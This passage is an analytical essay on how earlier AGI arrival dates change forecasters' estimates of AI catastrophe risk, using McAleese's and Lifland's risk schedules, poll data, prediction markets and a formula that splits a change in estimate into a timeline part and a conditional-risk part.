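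He then guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, which amounts to saying that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. He considered three influences on the pace. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, so the risk might fall quickly and then more slowly. But their numbers are growing, and their experiments become more relevant as the methods they study get closer to the ones developers will use for superintelligence. Both of these would make the risk fall faster later on. McAleese guessed that the three roughly balance, so that the risk falls in a straight line:

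r(t) = 50% − 1 point × (t − 2022).

| Arrival | Conditional risk | Rise compared with 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 22% | – |
| 2040 | 32% | 10 points |
| 2033 | 39% | 17 points |

On these numbers, bringing superintelligence forward from 2050 to 2033 nearly doubles the risk. Using them for AGI timelines also assumes that superintelligence follows soon after AGI.

The model doesn't measure the slope. McAleese called his numbers very uncertain and considered an answer within a factor of ten good enough, because he wanted to compare AI with other existential risks that differ from each other by far more. Here a factor of ten matters a lot. Moving from 2050 to 2033 adds about 5 points at 0.3 points a year, but about 30 at 1.8 points a year, the slope that would bring the risk down to zero in 2050.

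The increase also depends on whether each extra year before AGI lowers the risk by the same number of points. To represent diminishing returns, suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year removes 2% of whatever risk is left. The first year then removes one point, and each later year removes less. The risk is about 40% if AGI arrives in 2033 and 28% if it arrives in 2050, so moving the date from 2050 to 2033 adds about 12 points instead of 17.

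McAleese asked whether delaying superintelligence would make humanity safer overall, since a delay would also postpone the protection an aligned superintelligence could give against other dangers. He used estimates from Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 10,000 for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes combined, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. After adding natural pandemics, McAleese got a total of about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 1/300 of the one percentage point he thought a year of alignment research would remove. If these were the only other dangers, even a 1,000-year delay would add little risk.

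Other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. McAleese combined these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might help humanity survive these other dangers, which people would otherwise have to survive without its help before facing AI as well. McAleese concluded that hurrying makes sense only if each year without superintelligence adds more than about one percentage point of other risk.

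A risk of 8% spread evenly over a century is less than a tenth of a point a year. Moving superintelligence from 2050 to 2033 would therefore remove at most about 1.4 points of non-AI risk, while adding 17 points of AI risk. The comparison could change if most of the danger from engineered pandemics falls within the next few decades, or if alignment research removes much less than a point of AI risk a year. A shorter timeline should lower the non-AI part of answers to questions about extinction from any cause, such as the one at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security.

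### Lifland's flatter schedule

Lifland's 2022 schedule is much less steep. His overall estimate was about 50%, and he divided the other 50% into three ways of avoiding catastrophe:

- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and common-sense precautions are enough (10%).
- Researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs but without much help from governance (20%).
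- Hard technical work succeeds because governments and companies also slow down, which gives researchers a long time with AI that is useful to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe (20%).

He thought the date hardly matters to the first and matters most to the second, because a later AGI leaves more time for technical work and for training researchers. He was unsure how much a delay would help the second, since a longer timeline might include less time with strong AI systems. He was not sure that delay helps the third at all. It could bring more warning shots, but by then the leading developers might be people who don't care about alignment and would be harder to coordinate with. He guessed that the overall effect of delay was slightly positive.

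He turned these views into a risk for each period in which AGI might arrive, and gave a probability that it would arrive in that period. The last two columns of the table keep his risks but replace his probabilities with illustrative ones for a much shorter timeline. The illustrative probabilities roughly match the median dates given by attendees at the 2026 summit, which were 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance.

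| Arrival of AGI | Conditional risk | Lifland's probability, 2022 | Contribution | Illustrative probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–30 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% | 25% | 15.00% |
| 2030–40 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% | 60% | 33.00% |
| 2040–60 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% | 10% | 5.00% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% | 5% | 2.25% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 55.25% |

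The total rises by about 5 points. Lifland's 2022 probabilities imply a median of around 2050, so the change in timeline is roughly the same as the one that adds 17 points on McAleese's line. None of the 5 points comes from a deadline effect, because both sets of probabilities add up to 100% and the estimate has no end date.

No change in timelines could add much more, because the total is an average of the five risks and must stay between 45% and 65%. Someone who went from being certain that AGI would arrive after 2060 to being certain that it would arrive between 2025 and 2030 would raise their estimate by only 15 points. If a person who accepts Lifland's schedule goes from 20% to 60%, something other than their timeline must have changed.

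Lifland's slope is as much a guess as McAleese's. He described his answer as exploratory and the schedule as a very rough translation of intuitions into numbers. The risks for neighbouring periods always differ by exactly five percentage points, so they probably reflect his general view that time matters somewhat rather than five separate judgements.

### How much other people's schedules add

About 40 people answered each question in Lifland's poll, and most gave steeper schedules than his. The table applies the same two sets of probabilities to several of these schedules. The McAleese row uses the middle of each period and counts the risk after 2060 as zero, since his line reaches zero in 2072. The median row uses each period's median answer.

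| Schedule | Before 2025 | 2025–30 | 2030–40 | 2040–60 | After 2060 | Total, 2022 → shorter timeline | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katja Grace | 12% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% | 7.7% → 10.6% | 2.9 |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50.5% → 55.3% | 4.8 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 34.6% → 42.3% | 7.7 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 60.7% → 75.0% | 14.3 |
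| Median of the poll | 87% | 75% | 65% | 46% | 34% | 49.5% → 64.1% | 14.6 |
| McAleese's line | 49% | 45% | 37% | 22% | 0% | 20.0% → 35.7% | 15.7 |

(Grace, who works at AI Impacts, gave no answer for arrival before 2025, so the first figure in her row repeats her answer for 2025–30. It makes almost no difference to her total.)

The same change of timeline raises people's estimates by between 3 and 16 points. Lifland and the median respondent start within a point of each other, at about 50%, but the median respondent's estimate rises three times as much. Grace's estimate rises by the fewest points, but it grows by more than a third, while Lifland's grows by about a tenth. When someone says that shorter timelines have raised their estimate "a lot", it helps to know whether they mean in points or in proportion.

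Kokotajlo's schedule is flat after 2040 and steep before it. Moving AGI from 2070 to 2050 would add nothing to his estimate, while moving it from 2050 to 2027 would add 40 points. So the effect of a shorter timeline also depends on which years probability moves from and to. Many forecasters have already moved most of their probability into the years where the schedule is steepest. If they accept his risks, each further year of shortening adds more to their estimates than it did when they expected AGI in mid-century.

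Greenblatt's figures show that a typical timeline revision has little effect on a catastrophe estimate. In 2025 he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2029 by ten percentage points. If all ten had moved from his 2025–30 period to his 2030–40 period, then under his schedule, his catastrophe estimate would have fallen by 10% × (53 − 41), or 1.2 points. People usually round such estimates to the nearest five or ten points, so a change that small would not be noticeable. Full automation of AI research may come somewhat before AGI, but the size of the effect would be similar.

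These rises apply only if respondents would still give the same risks they gave in the poll. A forecaster who has watched companies and governments handle AI since then may have changed every number in the schedule. The poll didn't define AGI, and one reader asked which definition Lifland was using. Someone who means an AI that can do ordinary office work will see less danger in an early arrival than someone who means an AI that outperforms every expert. The respondents also chose to answer a question about AI risk on forums where many people already worry about it, so their median is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

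### Conditional forecasts on public platforms

Forecasting sites have some newer estimates of the risk given AGI, but published estimates vary enormously. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a Metaculus question, stood at 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters. If the risk given AGI is 2%, Cotra's whole revision raises the estimate for 2036 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?* gave a 69% chance that the median will be above 10% and a 25% chance that it will be above 20%. The market defines AGI as AI that is better at AI research than the average human AI researcher working without AI. No time to prepare for AGI will be left when the market resolves, yet traders think the median will probably be 20% or lower. But the market is tiny, and by then researchers will have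 learned much else that could change their estimates.

Another Manifold market, "Doom if AGI by 2040?", stood at 45%. With that conditional risk, Cotra's revision would raise the 2036 estimate by 9 points, from about 7% to 16%.

Part of the gap between 2% and 45% comes from differences in the outcome being estimated. The Metaculus question requires human extinction within five years of AGI, while "doom" usually also includes a permanent loss of control in which people survive. Incentives may explain some of the rest. A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of similar questions on Manifold, points out that traders in many such markets cannot benefit if the answer is yes. These markets therefore work as polls weighted by mana, the site's play money. A trader who wanted only to win mana would bet on survival however likely doom seemed, because only that bet can win.

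Neither conditional forecast shows how much forecasters think the risk of doom changes with each year that AGI arrives sooner. The Metaculus question covers AGI arriving at any date before the question closes in 2036, and the Manifold one groups all arrivals before 2040 together. To measure that change, we would need matching questions about doom if AGI arrives in years such as 2028, 2035 and 2045, with the same definitions of AGI and doom in each.

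### Splitting a rise into two parts

In practice people often change their timeline and their view of the danger together. The amount due to each then depends on which change we count first. Averaging the two orders removes this problem. If f₀ and r₀ are the old values for each period and f₁ and r₁ the new ones, the total change in the estimate is exactly

Σ (f₁ − f₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ (r₁ − r₀) × (f₀ + f₁)/2.

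The first sum, the timeline part, multiplies each change in the probability of arrival by the average of the old and new risks. The second sum, the conditional-risk part, multiplies each change in risk by the average of the old and new probabilities. Demographers use the same method to split the difference between two countries' death rates into a part from having more old people and a part from higher mortality at each age.

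Take a forecaster who estimates the probability of catastrophe by 2100 and has revised everything:

| | AGI before 2040 | AGI 2040–2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability of arrival | 20% | 50% | |
| Old conditional risk | 30% | 20% | 16% |
| New probability of arrival | 60% | 30% | |
| New conditional risk | 40% | 30% | 33% |

The estimate has risen by 17 points. The timeline part is

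0.4 × 35 − 0.2 × 25 = 14 − 5 = 9 points,

and the conditional-risk part is

10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4 = 4 + 4 = 8 points.

The timeline would account for 8 of the 17 points if we changed it first and 10 if we changed it second. The formula averages the two, which gives 9 points.

The 9 points still combine a deadline effect with a possible preparation effect. We can separate them by using the average risks, 35% for the early period and 25% for the late one, under both timelines. The chance of AGI by 2100 rose from 70% to 90%. The average risk given arrival by then rose from 27.9% to 31.7%, because more of the arrivals are now early. Applying the same averaging again gives

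deadline effect: 0.2 × 29.8 ≈ 6 points,

preparation effect: 3.8 × 0.8 ≈ 3 points.

So although this forecaster's timeline became much shorter, less than a fifth of the rise can come from having less time to prepare. Even those 3 points count as a preparation effect only if the early period is more dangerous because of the lost time.

### Why a common cause escapes the formula

The formula shows which numbers changed but not why. The forecaster mentioned earlier was unsure whether scaling up opaque neural networks would be enough to produce AGI. This forecaster expects AGI sooner if scaling is enough, and puts the risk at 30% in that case and 10% otherwise, regardless of when AGI arrives.

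This forecaster's r(t) nevertheless slopes downward. AGI that arrives within 20 years was probably the result of scaling, so an early arrival is evidence of the more dangerous kind. When the forecaster's trust in scaling rises from 20% to 60%, the figures change as follows:

| Trust in scaling | AGI within 20 years / later | Risk if within 20 years / later | Catastrophe given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
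| 20% | 30% / 70% | 19.3% / 11.7% | 14% |
| 60% | 50% / 50% | 26.8% / 17.2% | 22% |

Applied to these figures, the formula assigns 1.7 of the 8 points to the timeline and 6.3 to the conditional risk. All 8 points come from a single change of mind about how developers will build AGI, and none from having less time. But because this example has no deadline, someone who saw only the result would mistake the 1.7 points for a preparation effect. A published schedule such as Lifland's or Kokotajlo's could contain the same kind of slope, mixed with a real preparation effect.

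The formula can also understate the effect of shorter timelines. Suppose companies believe AGI is close and start cutting safety tests to build it first. A forecaster who notices this would raise their risk estimate for every arrival date, and the formula would count the increase under conditional risk even though shorter timelines had caused it. The same happens if a closer date prompts someone to study the danger for the first time, as Hinton described, and they conclude that it is greater than they had assumed.

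A forecaster could separate these cases by saying how far their estimate would fall if governments delayed AGI by ten years without changing how developers build it. The forecaster in the scaling example would say zero, while McAleese's line implies ten percentage points, at least for arrival dates before the 2060s.
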